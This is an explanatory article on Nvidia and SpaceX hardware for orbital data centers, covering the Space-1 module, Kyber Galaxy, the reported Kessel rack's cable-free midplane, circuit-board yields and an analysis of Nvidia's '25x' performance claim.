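# SpaceX's Kessel rack and Nvidia's hardware for orbital data centers

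## What Nvidia and SpaceX have announced, and what has only been reported

An orbital data center is one or more solar-powered satellites that carry data-center computing hardware, run AI models and send the results to the ground. In 2026 the American companies Nvidia and SpaceX began designing such hardware together. Nvidia's processors do much of the world's AI computing, and SpaceX builds rockets and satellites and now develops AI models too. Kessel is the reported codename of a rack of Nvidia processors that SpaceX is designing for itself. Kyber Galaxy is an orbital computer that Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 as a joint design with SpaceX.

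### Why companies want computers in orbit

The main reason to put data centers in orbit is electricity. SpaceX argues in *Starmind*, a web page on its planned AI satellites, that computing in orbit is the fastest way to expand because power on Earth is getting harder to find. The satellites would fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles and keeps nearly the same angle to the Sun all year. If the orbit follows the line between day and night, the solar panels get almost continuous sunlight. A satellite also needs no land or grid connection, and it avoids the growing public opposition to data centers on the ground, as Techstrong.it noted in *SpaceX and NVIDIA team up for Starmind orbital AI*.

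SpaceX expects to cut the power it uses for cooling to about a tenth, since a satellite doesn't need chillers, fans or cooling towers. But in a vacuum, there is no air to carry heat away from the hot parts. "In space, there's no convection, there's just radiation," Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in March, as TechBriefly reported in *Nvidia unveils space computing platforms for orbital data centers* (2026). All the heat has to leave as infrared radiation, mostly from large panels.

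Nvidia also promotes a use for orbital computing that has little to do with power. Earth-observation satellites collect more images and sensor readings than they can cheaply send down. A computer in orbit could analyze the data there and transmit only the findings. In *Space Computing*, an earlier version of its product page, Nvidia said this would cut the delay from hours to minutes. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) treats this as a more concrete use than taking over AI work from the ground. SpaceX, however, is building its satellites mainly for the latter.

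Nobody has yet shown that either use is profitable. TechSpot cites experts who warn that orbital data centers are still years away, with unclear economics and serious risks from radiation, debris, heat and latency (the delay in sending data back and forth). Launches are also expensive and scarce. SpaceX plans to solve the launch problem with Starship, its very large rocket, and Musk's case for computing in orbit assumes that Starship will become fully reusable.

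### From a single processor to a rack

Kessel and Kyber Galaxy both derive from a machine that already exists on the ground, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72.

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding them over and over. A GPU (graphics processing unit) performs thousands of these operations at once. It does most of the arithmetic in training, when a model learns from data, and in inference, when a finished model answers requests. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in every ordinary computer. In an AI machine, it schedules the work, supplies the GPUs with data and runs any other programs the model uses. Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 generation of GPU, and Vera is the CPU that goes with it.

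One GPU doesn't have enough memory for the largest models. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. Engineers therefore split a large model across many GPUs, which have to exchange partial results constantly. If the connection between them is slow, these expensive GPUs sit idle while they wait for data.

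NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection for this traffic, gives each Rubin GPU 3.6 terabytes a second to and from the other GPUs in the same rack. The network between racks is many times slower, at 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) a second for each GPU.

A rack is the cabinet that holds the processors in trays, flat units that slide in and out. The NVL72 has 18 compute trays with four GPUs and two CPUs in each, which makes 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It also has nine switch trays, whose chips route NVLink traffic between any two GPUs. Each switch tray handles 28.8 terabytes a second, so the nine together handle about 260, just enough for 72 GPUs at 3.6 terabytes a second each. In the standard rack, blocks of cable join the compute trays to the switch trays.

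Connections this fast let software treat the whole cabinet as a single machine with roughly 20 terabytes of GPU memory. The industry calls this a rack-scale system. This is part of the appeal of putting an entire rack on one satellite, since GPUs on separate satellites would have to work together over slower links. Nvidia (2026) announced in March that the Vera Rubin chips were in full production, and it has since begun shipping the racks to customers.

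### SpaceX as an AI company

SpaceX launches rockets and operates Starlink, a satellite internet network. In February 2026 it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in a deal that TechBriefly put at $1.25 trillion, intending to build data centers in space. xAI is now called SpaceXAI and develops the Grok models. SpaceX can therefore build an AI satellite, launch it, connect it to the ground through Starlink and use it to run its own models. It doesn't have its own processor, but it plans a chip factory with the carmaker Tesla.

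Most of SpaceX's computing is on the ground, where it is growing quickly. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 GPUs in 2026, bringing its total to nearly 1.44 million. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SpaceX has raised its 2027 target for data-center capacity to about 13 gigawatts.

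The first-generation satellite, Starmind AI1, is tiny by comparison. SpaceX puts the average power of its computing payload at 120 kilowatts, enough for about one rack, so matching 13 gigawatts would take more than 100,000 satellites. The factory SpaceX is building in Bastrop, Texas, is meant to produce thousands of AI satellites, starting in late 2027 at the earliest. Nearly all of the company's racks will therefore be in buildings on the ground for some years, and a rack design that works both there and in orbit would be worth far more to SpaceX than one for satellites alone.

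### From Space-1 to Kyber Galaxy

On 16 March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a computer for satellites with limited room and power. It also named six companies that were using its products for space missions, but SpaceX was not one of them. In June, SpaceX presented the design of AI1, a satellite with a wingspan of 70 meters.

On 4 August SpaceX announced that it would design AI1's computing payload with Nvidia, around Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, according to Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit*. A day later Shilov (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX will exclusively use Nvidia GPUs*, and Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*, reported that the commitment was exclusive. On 24 August Nvidia (2026) said that the first Starmind satellite would carry an "optimized" version of the NVL72, which engineers from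 Nvidia and SpaceXAI were adapting for orbit. The partners aimed to launch it in the fourth quarter of 2027 and to scale up in 2028, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026).

The name Kessel appeared on 11 November in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own 'Kessel' rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, which cited a SemiAnalysis report. According to that report, SpaceX was developing a custom NVL72 that kept the usual processors and switch trays but replaced the NVLink cables with a large circuit board. Later that month, the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, allowed SpaceX to deploy one million Starmind satellites, as Slashdot noted in *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026).

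On 1 December Nvidia (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a compact orbital version of the NVL72. Nvidia is designing it with SpaceX, which plans to fly it on its Starmind satellites. Despite the similar name, Kyber Galaxy is separate from Kyber, a ground rack that Nvidia is planning for the later Rubin Ultra GPUs.

### How strong the evidence is

Of this hardware, only the ground NVL72 has reached customers. The only evidence for Space-1 and Kyber Galaxy is Nvidia's own statements, which are good evidence of what the company intends to build but much weaker evidence of what it will deliver or when. Such intentions can shift quickly. In March Nvidia promised Space-1 "at a later date", and its product page still listed the module at the start of November. By 2 December Nvidia had rewritten the page around Kyber Galaxy and removed Space-1. Kyber Galaxy's launch is planned for 2027, but Nvidia has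 given no firm delivery date and attaches its usual legal caveat that it offers such products on a "when-and-if-available" basis.

The information about Kessel comes from a single report by SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware relayed it, and a day later ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026) retold the Tom's Hardware article in Russian, so neither adds independent confirmation. SemiAnalysis does follow SpaceX's building program closely. In their November article, Knuhtsen and colleagues claimed to have identified sites for more than 9 of the planned 13 gigawatts, though they are also openly enthusiastic about the company. When SemiAnalysis reported in July that problems with a circuit board had delayed the Kyber ground rack to 2028, Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed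 to 2028* (James, 2026).

Nvidia said in August that an adapted NVL72 for SpaceX's satellites was in development, so the existence of a machine of this kind is well supported even without SemiAnalysis's report. The codename, the details of the circuit board and the plan to use the same rack on the ground come from SemiAnalysis alone. Reports also differ on how closely Kessel is tied to space. The Tom's Hardware headline describes it as a system "for data centers in space", but the article gives orbital use as only part of its purpose, and ServerNews presents orbital use as a possibility.

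Neither company appears to have confirmed the name Kessel by 5 December 2026. Nvidia's rewritten product page describes Kyber Galaxy without mentioning it.

Kyber Galaxy, announced in December, is an Nvidia product that SpaceX is helping to design for its own satellites. The announcement makes it hard to keep reading the Kessel report as evidence that SpaceX is working separately from Nvidia, which was a natural interpretation in November. The question now is which company designs which part.

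All accounts agree that Nvidia designs the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches. SpaceX designs and launches the satellite, and Nvidia's product page also leaves the solar arrays, cooling and communications to its partners. The accounts disagree about whom to credit for the trays, the frame and whatever connects the processors to one another. Nvidia described joint work in August, while ServerNews wrote a day later that SpaceXAI had developed the space version. In November, SemiAnalysis attributed the custom rack to SpaceX. In December, TechSpot wrote that Nvidia had redesigned the rack and built it with SpaceX.

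## Nvidia's Space-1 module

Nvidia announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a Rubin computer for satellites, nearly five months before SpaceX committed to the same chips. The module is therefore the best evidence of what Nvidia planned to sell for orbit before SpaceX became involved. Its design may also carry over to the smaller of the two Kyber Galaxy versions that Nvidia described in December.

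### What the module contains

Huang presented Space-1 at GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference. The module combines Vera and Rubin processors. Nvidia expects it to run large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and to process data from a satellite's instruments as the data arrives.

For data centers on the ground, Nvidia joins two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU into a unit it calls a superchip. The link between the CPU and GPUs carries 1.8 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's specifications for the NVL72. The two GPUs together have 576 gigabytes of fast memory, and the CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of slower memory. Nvidia similarly describes Space-1 as a tightly integrated design with a high-bandwidth connection, but did not give the number of processors in its announcement.

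The main clue to that number is an image shown behind Huang during the keynote. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) noted that the image appeared to show two superchips, which would mean four GPUs and two CPUs. This is weak evidence, since a keynote image may be only an illustration. SiliconANGLE also suggested that a pair of chips could run in lockstep, doing every calculation twice and comparing the results to catch errors caused by radiation. This would roughly halve the useful computing power.

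One Rubin GPU could hold a model of about 500 billion parameters at four bits each, and four could hold about two trillion. Nvidia's statement that Space-1 can run large language models is therefore plausible however many GPUs the module has. But a four-GPU module would have one-eighteenth as many GPUs as an NVL72, so it could serve far fewer users at once.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA's Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) gives a longer parts list of six kinds of chip, including NVLink and Ethernet switches. Those six make up the whole Vera Rubin platform, but Nvidia's announcement doesn't say that the module contains all of them, and four GPUs can exchange data without a separate switch.

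### Jetson Orin and IGX Thor

In the same announcement, Nvidia promoted two much smaller computers for spacecraft, Jetson Orin and IGX Thor, which were already on sale. Jetson Orin dates from 2022 and was first developed for robots and similar machines. It uses Ampere, a GPU architecture three generations older than Rubin. In Network World's *Nvidia joins push for data centers in space* (2026), Chen Su, who heads Nvidia's marketing of AI products for use outside data centers, called Jetson Orin the most popular GPU for space. IGX Thor uses Blackwell, the generation just before Rubin, and has eight times the computing power of the previous standard for AI in space, according to Network World.

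Satellite operators use these computers to analyze images on board, for example to report that a bridge has collapsed. This established business needs far less computing power than a chatbot with many users. With Space-1, Nvidia tried to bring data center processors to the same market and to supply companies that want to build data centers in orbit.

### Who said they would use it

In March, Nvidia named six companies that were using its "accelerated computing platforms", a phrase that covers every product in the announcement, including those for processing satellite data on the ground. Five of the companies supplied statements, but only one statement mentions Space-1.

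| Company | Business | Nvidia hardware named in its statement |
|---|---|---|
| Aetherflux | Solar power and computing in orbit | Space-1 |
| Axiom Space | Commercial space stations | No statement |
| Kepler Communications | Data relay between satellites | Jetson Orin |
| Planet | Daily images of the Earth | None |
| Sophia Space | Computing modules in orbit for other companies' software | Jetson Orin |
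| Starcloud | Orbital data centers | None |

Aetherflux's chief executive, Baiju Bhatt, praised the module's performance and energy efficiency but mentioned no order, quantity or launch date. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) reported that Aetherflux planned to use Space-1. The startup had said in late 2025 that it intended to launch its first data center satellite in the first quarter of 2027.

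The other companies had flown or tested older hardware. Mobility Engineering Technology reported that Kepler had 40 Jetson Orin modules on ten satellites. Planet had tested Thor and intended to put it on its next generation of imaging satellites, according to ISS Tracker's *Nvidia unveils AI computing module for space-based data centers* (2026). In November 2025, Starcloud had launched a single H100, a data center GPU from the generation between Ampere and Blackwell. It planned to put a cluster of GPUs in orbit in 2027. Of the five, Starcloud seems the most likely customer for Space-1, since it mentioned training and running AI models in orbit in its statement, but it didn't commit to any particular product.

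Some press coverage blurred these differences. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) wrote that the six companies were "understood to have already deployed the platform", which can't be true of Space-1 because Nvidia wasn't yet selling it. Payload's *Nvidia Unveils New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers* correctly reported that the companies were using other Nvidia products in the meantime.

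By early November, Nvidia's web page on space computing had a different list of partners for orbital data centers. Axiom, Kepler, Sophia Space and Starcloud remained, and Nvidia had added Cowboy Space Corporation, Firefly Aerospace, Muon Space and Vast. Aetherflux no longer appeared under that name. The list came directly after a sentence about Space-1, but Nvidia didn't say any of the eight had chosen the module.

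### Testing the claim of "up to 25x"

Nvidia has given one performance figure for Space-1. In March it said the module's Rubin GPU delivers "up to 25x more AI compute" than the H100 for inference in space. The wording of the November web page confirms that this compares single GPUs, so the figure doesn't indicate how many the module has. Nvidia didn't explain how it arrived at the number. The following reconstruction is based on its published specifications.

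Chip makers state peak speed in petaflops, or quadrillions of arithmetic operations a second. The peak depends heavily on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less memory to store, so a chip can process more of them each second. They are also less precise, because four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 256 for eight bits. Rubin can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while the shortest format in the H100's specifications is 8-bit.

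Peak speed also depends on sparsity. If developers prune a model so that many of its parameters are zero, in a pattern the chip supports, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. "Dense" figures assume it skips none. Nvidia lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 3.96 petaflops, but notes in a datasheet footnote that this assumes sparsity and that the dense speed is half as high. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 4-bit peaks of 50 petaflops with sparsity and 35 without.

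The ratio between the two GPUs therefore varies widely with the choice of figures:

| Comparison | Rubin (petaflops) | H100 (petaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse 4-bit against dense 8-bit | 50 | 1.98 | 25 |
| Dense 4-bit against dense 8-bit | 35 | 1.98 | 18 |
| Sparse 4-bit against sparse 8-bit | 50 | 3.96 | 13 |
| Dense 8-bit on both | 17.5 | 1.98 | 9 |
| Dense 16-bit on both | 4 | 0.99 | 4 |

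Only the first row matches Nvidia's claim, and it matches closely. Nvidia most likely divided Rubin's highest figure by the H100's dense 8-bit figure. If so, the comparison favors Rubin by using a shorter number format and counting sparsity for Rubin but not for the H100. It would also describe the ordinary Rubin chip on the ground, with no allowance for a lower speed in orbit, where power and cooling are limited.

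Comparing across number formats is useful because developers can often convert a finished model to 4-bit numbers with little loss of quality, and the H100's arithmetic units can't match the resulting gain. But the ratio compares numbers of operations, and a 4-bit operation is less precise than an 8-bit one, so Rubin doesn't necessarily give 25 times as many answers of the same quality. For a model that needs 8-bit precision, Rubin's peak advantage is about nine times.

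Memory speed may limit performance more than peak arithmetic does. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the parameters the model uses from memory. With few users, this reading takes most of the time. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 terabytes a second, 5.7 times the H100's 3.35. If Rubin used four-bit parameters and the H100 eight-bit ones, Rubin would read them about 11 times as fast. When the GPU answers many requests together, it can use each parameter several times after reading it once, so arithmetic speed matters more.

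For a satellite, computing per watt matters at least as much as the speed of each chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but Nvidia hasn't published a figure for Space-1. SpaceX's planned satellite allows a rough estimate, since 120 kilowatts for about one rack comes to 1.7 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU, including its share of the CPUs and switches. At that power and full speed, Rubin would do three to four times as much dense 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100. On the comparison that yields the 25x figure, it would do about ten times as much per watt. By either measure, the gain from a fixed supply of solar power would be well below 25x.

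### What Nvidia did not disclose

Nvidia didn't publish the module's dimensions, mass, power consumption or price, though it promoted Space-1 for satellites where size, mass and power are limited. It also gave no radiation rating, which measures how much radiation the electronics can withstand. Mobility Engineering Technology reported that Huang said "Thor is radiation approved" in the keynote, but he was referring to the smaller computer. Huang also said cooling was still unsolved.

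It was also unclear when the module would be available. Su told Network World that it would be available in 2027, while Mobility Engineering Technology wrote that Nvidia expected it "later this year", meaning 2026. Su's date deserves more weight because it came from a named Nvidia manager and because the module's cooling was unfinished. Nvidia didn't commit to either year in its announcement.

Without these details, nobody outside Nvidia and its partners could design a satellite around Space-1 or compare its cost with that of a ground-based computer. Nvidia's March announcement was closer to a product plan than a finished design.

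### The NVL4-class version

Nvidia (2026) announced a 72-GPU system for SpaceX's first Starmind satellite, but for more than two months afterward, the company's web page listed only Space-1 for orbital data centers.

The rewritten page from December instead lists Kyber Galaxy, which Nvidia says brings "NVL72- and Vera Rubin NVL4-class performance" to orbit. It still lists Jetson Orin and IGX Thor as the smaller computers for work on board a satellite.

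The number in names such as NVL4 and NVL72 is the number of GPUs that NVLink connects. Vera Rubin NVL4 is a product for use on the ground, with four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs, the same numbers as in one compute tray of an NVL72 rack. An NVLink bridge connects the four GPUs, so they don't need the rack's switch trays. Their combined peak is 200 petaflops in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 3,600 for the full rack.

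The four-GPU design that Nvidia wants to adapt for orbit has a counterpart on the ground, as does the 72-GPU version. Nvidia (2026) promoted this counterpart, the NVL4, in June for scientific supercomputing, such as climate and nuclear fusion simulations. Manufacturers including Dell and HPE planned liquid-cooled racks with up to 144 GPUs, and Nvidia expected the first systems in the last quarter of 2026.

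The NVL4-class version may well be Space-1 under a new name, or its direct successor. It has the same processors and would suit the same kind of satellite, one far too small for a full rack. If SiliconANGLE read the keynote image correctly, the two also have the same number of GPUs. But "NVL4-class" describes a level of performance, and Nvidia hasn't published the layout of either machine. Its December page doesn't say that Kyber Galaxy replaces Space-1.

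It is also unclear how far SpaceX is involved in the smaller version. The title of Nvidia's December announcement mentions only the NVL72, which is about the size of computer that Starmind AI1 is meant to carry. But Nvidia intends the joint work to produce a reference architecture, a published design that other companies can build from, and a four-GPU computer would be feasible for many more of them. The December page doesn't indicate whether Nvidia still plans to release the Space-1 module, which Aetherflux had endorsed by name.

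## How Kessel connects 72 GPUs without cables

In Nvidia's standard NVL72 rack, about 5,000 copper cables carry data between the GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, Kessel would replace them with one very thick circuit board. This could make the rack quicker to assemble and perhaps more compact, but the board would be hard to manufacture.

### How data crosses the standard rack

Suppose a GPU near the top of the rack has finished its share of a calculation, and a GPU near the bottom needs the result. In an article for SemiAnalysis, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe the hardware along the route:

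1. The signal leaves the first GPU and crosses the board it sits on to the back of the compute tray.
2. There it enters a connector, a block of small metal contacts that mate when a technician slides the tray into the rack.
3. A copper cable behind the trays takes it to one of the nine switch trays.
4. A second connector leads to the switch tray's board and to one of its four switch chips, which routes the data toward the right compute tray.
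5. The signal leaves the switch tray through a connector, and another cable takes it to the second GPU's tray.

Nvidia calls the cable assembly a copper spine. Each cable contains a pair of wires that carry the same signal with opposite polarity. The receiver measures the difference between the two, so interference that affects both wires equally cancels out.

The number of cables depends on the bandwidth. Each GPU has 3.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, half for sending and half for receiving. One pair of wires carries 200 gigabits a second each way, so each GPU needs 72 pairs. Two pairs run from every GPU to each of the rack's 36 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. The 72 GPUs need 5,184 pairs in total.

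The previous generation of the rack had as many cables but half the bandwidth. Nvidia doubled the speed by sending signals in both directions over the same pair at once. The two signals add together on the wire, so the circuit at each end has to subtract a copy of its own transmission to recover the incoming signal. Chu and colleagues point out that a slight timing error in that copy can break the link. But without this method, Nvidia would have needed about 10,000 cables, and even 5,000 had caused reliability problems.

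Nvidia has since lowered its bandwidth figure for the whole rack, from the 260 terabytes a second it still gave in July to 216 by late November, or 3 for each GPU. If all 72 pairs are still in use, each pair now carries about 167 gigabits a second in each direction instead of 200. Nvidia gave no reason. The hardware may run more slowly than planned, or the new figure may leave out overhead such as error correction.

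Kessel uses the same Nvidia GPUs and switches as the standard rack, so it should have the same bandwidth, as long as signals degrade no more in the board than they do in cables.

### The cables Nvidia had already removed

Nvidia had eliminated almost all the data cables inside the trays before anyone reported on Kessel. In the previous generation, cables in each compute tray linked the network chips to the sockets at the front. Workers had to fit them into a crowded space and easily scratched or damaged them. In the Vera Rubin tray, the boards instead plug into a small circuit board that stands across the middle of the tray.

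At the CES trade show in January, Huang said the new design cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. By July, Nvidia put the assembly time at one minute. NVLink signals in the switch trays now run entirely through the board, and the only data cable left inside connects a small management computer.

Nvidia accordingly advertises "cable-free" trays, but thousands of cables still connect the trays to one another. Kessel's reported change concerns those.

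The cables between trays are harder to replace than the ones inside the compute tray. To do without cables inside the tray, Nvidia moved the network chips to the front, next to the sockets. The signals that cross the tray are now of a slower kind, at 64 gigabits a second per lane, which a good circuit board can carry over half a meter. SpaceX can't use slower signals between trays, because NVLink has to run at full speed there.

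### What SemiAnalysis reported

SemiAnalysis published its report on Kessel as a post on X. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized it the same day in *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化* (2026), which is more detailed than most accounts. According to that summary, Kessel keeps the standard rack's 18 compute trays, its processors, and its switch trays.

Kessel's compute trays and switch trays stand back to back and plug into opposite sides of a board in the middle of the rack, called a midplane. The midplane is passive, meaning it has copper paths but no chips. It needs no power and has no electronics that could fail, but it can't amplify a weak signal. It has 84 layers and uses an M10-grade insulating material.

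A signal would still travel from one compute tray to a switch tray and then to another compute tray, but through copper paths inside the midplane instead of cables.

SemiAnalysis described Kessel as a miniature version of Nvidia's Kyber rack, which also has a midplane but connects 144 GPUs. It reported that SpaceX meant to buy more of Kessel's parts itself.

IT之家 and ServerNews don't give the size of the midplane or the orientation of the trays, which affects how far signals have to travel. In Kyber, the compute trays stand upright, at right angles to the switch trays, so every compute tray crosses every switch tray somewhere on the midplane. This allows many short connections. If all of Kessel's trays lay flat, a signal from the lowest compute tray would have to travel most of the height of the midplane to reach the highest switch tray.

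### Layers, vias and signal loss

A printed circuit board is a stack of thin copper layers with insulation between them. The manufacturer etches each copper layer into narrow paths, called traces, and then presses the layers together under heat. To connect one layer to another, it drills a hole, called a via, through the stack and plates the wall of the hole with copper. In Kessel, a signal would enter from a connector, go down a via to an inner layer, follow a trace and leave through another via.

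Traces on the same layer can't cross, which is the main reason the board needs so many layers. If Kessel keeps NVLink's current signaling, its midplane has to carry the same 5,184 pairs as the cable spine. It also needs layers of solid copper between the signal layers to shield them from each other. If half of the 84 layers carried signals, each signal layer would hold more than 120 pairs. A high-end server motherboard has 15 to 20 layers in total, according to ServerNews, and Chu and colleagues put the figure at 32 for the board in Nvidia's switch tray.

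Fast signals also lose more strength in a circuit board than in a cable. This loss, called insertion loss, increases with frequency. Part of it occurs in the copper, because high-frequency current flows mostly near the surface of a trace, where roughness adds resistance. The insulation also absorbs some of the signal's energy and turns it into heat. Vias add to the loss because they change the signal's path abruptly, which reflects some of the signal back toward its source.

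A via often extends deeper than the signal needs to go, and the unused end causes reflections of its own. Manufacturers can drill out that part from the other side of the board. For each hole, the drill must stop close to the layer that carries the signal without cutting into it. Sanmina, a board maker, offers these "backdrilled" holes in boards of more than 70 layers, according to its product page *High Technology Interconnect Solutions*.

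Better materials reduce the loss. A board's insulation is glass cloth soaked in resin, and manufacturers buy it as laminate sheets already covered with copper. The industry grades laminates by comparison with Megtron, a Panasonic product line. An M7 laminate matches the electrical properties of Megtron 7, and higher grades absorb less of the signal. The main boards in the Vera Rubin rack use M8 and M9. Kessel's M10 would be a higher grade than either.

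Makers of high-grade laminates also use smoother copper and sometimes replace the glass cloth with quartz cloth. Quartz costs several times as much as the best glass and is much harder to process, so more boards fail in the factory. As of February, Nvidia was considering switching some Vera Rubin boards from quartz back to glass, according to Chu and colleagues.

SpaceX would be returning to the large circuit boards that computer makers used to connect racks of equipment long before they used cable assemblies. As speeds rose, computer makers added layers to the boards and improved the materials. Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* describes boards of 30 or more layers from that period. Servers later gained more cables because cables preserved fast signals more cheaply than better boards did. Nvidia went back to boards inside the Vera Rubin trays, expecting the savings in assembly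 and factory rejects to outweigh the cost of better materials. SpaceX would be counting on the same tradeoff with a much larger board and faster signals.

### What the midplane would improve

Easier assembly is the only likely benefit mentioned in coverage of Kessel. ServerNews, retelling the Tom's Hardware article, wrote that removing so many high-speed cable connections could simplify assembly but would hardly lower production costs. Nvidia's experience with its trays makes the claim about assembly credible. Workers would slide 27 trays into a finished board, with no spine of 5,000 cables to build and test. Much of the difficulty would shift to the factory that makes the board.

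Kessel may be smaller than the standard rack, judging by its layout. The standard rack holds its 27 trays in one stack. Putting the switch trays behind the compute trays would reduce the stack to 18 positions, a third fewer, but it would also make the rack deeper, so the total volume might not shrink by much. "Miniature Kyber" refers to the number of GPUs and doesn't imply that Kessel is smaller than an NVL72. TechSpot reported that Kyber Galaxy, which also has no cables, is a third the size and weight of the NVL72. A reduction that large would have to come from much more than the wiring.

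The effect on weight is also uncertain. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* cites a technical analysis of Kyber for the claim that cables would add more than 30% to the weight. But a midplane is heavy. Sanmina's *Mission-critical PCB Design and Manufacturing at Global Scale* advertises boards about one centimeter thick. A square meter of board that thick would weigh at least 20 kilograms, and its copper could add a good deal more.

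The midplane's resistance to vibration is also an inference, since neither IT之家 nor ServerNews mentions it, but it would be valuable in a rack that has to survive a rocket launch. Shaking can make cables rub against each other or pull on their connectors, while a trace inside a solid board can't move separately from the board. The connectors would still be a weak point because the two sides of the midplane would need more than 20,000 signal contacts in total, and each tray could shift slightly against its contacts. SpaceX would need a frame that holds the trays and the midplane rigidly together.

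The design also makes repairs harder. If a trace or via inside the midplane failed on the ground, technicians would need access to both the front and the back of the rack to remove all 27 trays and replace the whole board. In orbit, the rack would have to keep working without the failed connection.

### Why more layers mean more rejects

A defect in one layer can make an entire board useless, as ServerNews noted, and this risk grows with the number of layers. Suppose each layer independently has a 99.5% chance of being good. The yield, or share of finished boards that work, is then 0.995ⁿ for boards with *n* layers.

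The table shows the result for that success rate and two others. The 20-layer column represents an ordinary server motherboard, and the 84-layer column represents Kessel. The other two columns use the layer counts that different sources give for Kyber. All the percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates of real factory performance.

| Chance that each layer is good | 20 layers | 78 layers | 84 layers | 156 layers |
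|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 68% | 66% | 46% |
| 99% | 82% | 46% | 43% | 21% |

If a factory made each layer without a defect 99.5% of the time, it would discard about one in ten 20-layer boards and about one in three 84-layer boards. Raising that rate to 99.9% would reduce the discarded 84-layer boards to about one in twelve.

Real yields don't follow this rule, partly because manufacturers inspect the inner layers before pressing them together, so they can discard a bad layer while it is still cheap instead of losing a finished board. They can also build a thick board from several thinner ones. Analysts describe Kyber's midplane as three 26-layer sections pressed into one 78-layer board, according to James. In the model, with a 99.5% yield per layer, a factory that tested each section before pressing them together would discard 12% of the sections,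 while one that tested only finished boards would discard 32% of the boards.

Other problems affect the whole board at once and make the model too optimistic. The layers have to line up precisely, but each pressing can shift or stretch them a little. A via through a centimeter of material is so deep and narrow that it is difficult to drill straight and plate evenly. A single misplaced hole can ruin the board even if every layer was perfect.

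Yield depends on a board's area as well as its thickness, since a larger board has more places for a defect. Finer traces are also easier to break. Two boards with the same number of layers can therefore have very different yields.

Kessel's layer count is high but not unprecedented. Sanmina advertises boards with more than 90 layers, and I-Connect007 reported that some boards in Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers, including the small midplane inside a compute tray, have up to 104. But Kessel's midplane is far larger, because it has to span all the trays rather than fit inside one less than five centimeters high, and it has to carry faster signals. The M10 laminate may also cause problems that manufacturers haven't yet encountered in volume production.

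SemiAnalysis was unsure that SpaceX could solve these problems. According to IT之家, it considered a board with fewer layers easier to make but left open whether that would be enough. It saw the main question as whether a midplane becomes practical when it connects fewer GPUs.

### Nvidia's Kyber midplane

Nvidia's Kyber rack is the closest comparison. Its 144 GPUs sit in trays that stand upright like books on a shelf. According to James, a cabled version would need more than 20,000 cables. That figure probably counts each wire separately, since 144 GPUs with 72 pairs each would need about 10,400 pairs. Either way, a cabled Kyber would need twice as many cables as the NVL72, and Nvidia chose a midplane to avoid them.

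Kyber does have some cables, though. Another SemiAnalysis article, *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), describes a prototype with copper cables inside the switch trays. The cables run from the switch chips to the connectors at the edge because the distance is too long for traces.

Sources disagree about how many layers Kyber's midplane has. In July, James and 龙 cited analyses that put the number at 78. In November, IT之家 and ServerNews gave 156.

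The most likely explanation is that 156 is the total number of layers in two boards. Patel and colleagues describe two midplanes in each Kyber rack, one for each group of 72 GPUs, and two 78-layer boards would total 156. But IT之家 and ServerNews both say a single board has 156 layers. SemiAnalysis also argued that Kessel would be easier to make because it had fewer layers, which suggests it was comparing single boards. Nvidia may have changed the design after July, for example by pressing together six 26-layer sections instead of three. Patel and colleagues had already expected Nvidia to redo the prototype for Rubin Ultra.

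The answer affects how much easier Kessel would be to build. Based on the prototype's figures, one Kyber midplane carries 5,184 pairs, as many as Kessel's would.

| | Standard NVL72 | Kessel, as reported | Kyber, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Connection between trays | Cable spine | One midplane | Two midplanes |
| Pairs of wires or traces | 5,184 | 5,184 (inferred) | 10,368 (inferred) |
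| Layers in each midplane | None | 84 | 78 or 156 |
| Laminate of the midplane | None | M10 | M9 |

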